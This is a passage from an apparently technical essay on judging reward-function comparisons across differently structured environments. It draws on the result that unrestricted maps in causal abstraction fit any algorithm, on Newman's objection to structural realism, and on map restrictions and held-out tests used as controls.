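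The result of this test depends on the reward, so we should use the one we are testing. With de Blanc's published maps and equal weights on the old cells, a reward for arriving in cell 4 comes back unchanged, at distance 0. A reward for cell 1 comes back at distance 0.07 from the original. A reward for cell 2 or cell 3 comes back at distance 0.31, which is too blurred to be of much use.

A round trip can't detect a reversal, because translating back undoes it. The mirrored pairing also gives 0.316.

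### Why a free map matches almost anything

These controls matter most when an algorithm can choose from a large family of maps. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves a general result of this kind about causal abstraction, a way of testing whether a neural network carries out a particular algorithm. The researcher looks for a map that locates one of the algorithm's intermediate values in the network's internal activity, then replaces that value with the one from a different input. If the network's output changes as the algorithm's output would, the map passes.

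Sutter and colleagues showed that if the map can be any invertible function, some map passes for every algorithm and every network that meet five conditions:

- the possible inputs can be listed;
- different inputs always produce different activity in every layer;
- some activity in each layer can produce any given output;
- the network is large enough to fit the algorithm's steps in order;
- the network solves the task.

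The second condition explains most of the result. If the activity identifies the input, an unrestricted map can act as a lookup table that contains the algorithm's answers, so the network doesn't have to compute them.

They then trained such maps. In one task, a language model reads a sentence about one person giving something to another and has to name the recipient. Flexible maps reached 100% accuracy on networks with random weights, which can't do the task at all. In a model with 410 million parameters, which began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps, an eight-layer map was nearly perfect at every stage of training. Linear maps approached perfect accuracy only in the fully trained model. The flexible map failed when the test sentences contained names that weren't in the training sentences.

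As another control for reward comparisons, similar to using random networks, we can scramble the transitions of one model and search for a pairing again. If the distance stays small, the search wasn't using the dynamics.

The argument has an older form in philosophy. Bertrand Russell held that we know only the structure of the unperceived world, meaning the pattern of relations between its parts, and not what those relations are. Newman (1928), in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"*, objected that this would leave us knowing almost nothing. Suppose a pattern is drawn as dots and lines, and a collection has as many objects as there are dots. We can assign each object to its own dot and define a relation that holds between two objects whenever a line joins their dots. The collection then has that pattern, whatever the objects are. So if we know only that some relation with the pattern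 exists, we know only how many objects there are. The statement "some pairing makes these rewards agree" has the same defect.

### Restricting the maps

Newman considered the reply that only real relations count, not ones invented by listing pairs. He answered that an invented relation can coincide with a real one. If we name four objects a, α, β and γ, a list that links a with each of the others matches the relation "has a name from a different alphabet", which is real but trivial. Requiring the relation to be important doesn't help either, since we can't compare the importance of relations when all we know is which objects they link. His solution was to accept that we know at least one relation directly (an anchor, in the terms used here), such as which events are close together in space and time.

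The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Realism* (2007) describes a later reply by Melia and Saatsi, who propose keeping the meaning of words such as "extended", which apply to both observable and unobservable things. Demopoulos answers that the theory would still have little content beyond its observable consequences and the number of things. Similarly, in the corridor, shared sensor readings settle A and B but leave C open, because the reading "neither end" covers three new cells.

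Melia and Saatsi also suggest admitting only natural or causally significant properties. For reward comparisons, we can test a version of this restriction based on the dynamics. There are 4⁵ = 1,024 ways to map the five new cells to the four old ones. The table gives the number of maps for which the pulled-back old reward exactly equals each candidate, with each row adding one requirement.

| Requirement on the map | A | B | C |
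| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 81 | 81 | 81 |
| Every old cell has a counterpart | 36 | 36 | 36 |
| Every possible step stays possible | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| No step right becomes a move to the left | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Requiring every old cell to have a counterpart reduces the number of maps without favouring any candidate. The dynamics rule out C, and only the meaning of "right" distinguishes A from B. A restriction is useful if it removes maps that would make the wrong rewards agree. A count like this, or a test with a shuffled reward in a larger model, shows whether it does.

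Researchers in causal abstraction usually allow only linear maps. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports that in a network trained to judge whether two pairs of objects show the same relation, rotating the activity of one layer was enough to reveal the expected algorithm. But *Parasite Features* (2026) shows that linear maps can also imitate a variable by linking features that have no causal connection. Sutter and colleagues recommend linear maps only when there is reason to think that the network stores the information linearly. They found the linear results more convincing, but admit that they can't justify this formally.

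*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* takes a more permissive view. It connects the theorem to arguments by Hilary Putnam and John Searle that, on a loose enough definition, almost any physical system carries out almost any computation. It accepts that a network implements every algorithm that some map matches to it, because each such map gives a way to control the network, but it denies that every such match explains much. A good explanation should also predict what the system will do with new inputs, which a lookup table can't.

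We can fit the pairing on half of the recorded steps and measure the distance on the rest. This test suits rewards because people usually compare them to find out what an agent will do in situations nobody has recorded. A lookup table gives a distance of 0 on the first half and, if it assigns random partners to steps it doesn't contain, about 0.71 on the second.

The reason for a restriction also has to be independent of the resulting distance. A restriction can be justified by the fact that both robots use the same motor, which someone can check by looking at the motor, but not by the fact that a family of maps gave the lowest distance. Success on new data can't replace an anchor either, because the mirrored map of the corridor handles unseen steps exactly as well as the correct one.
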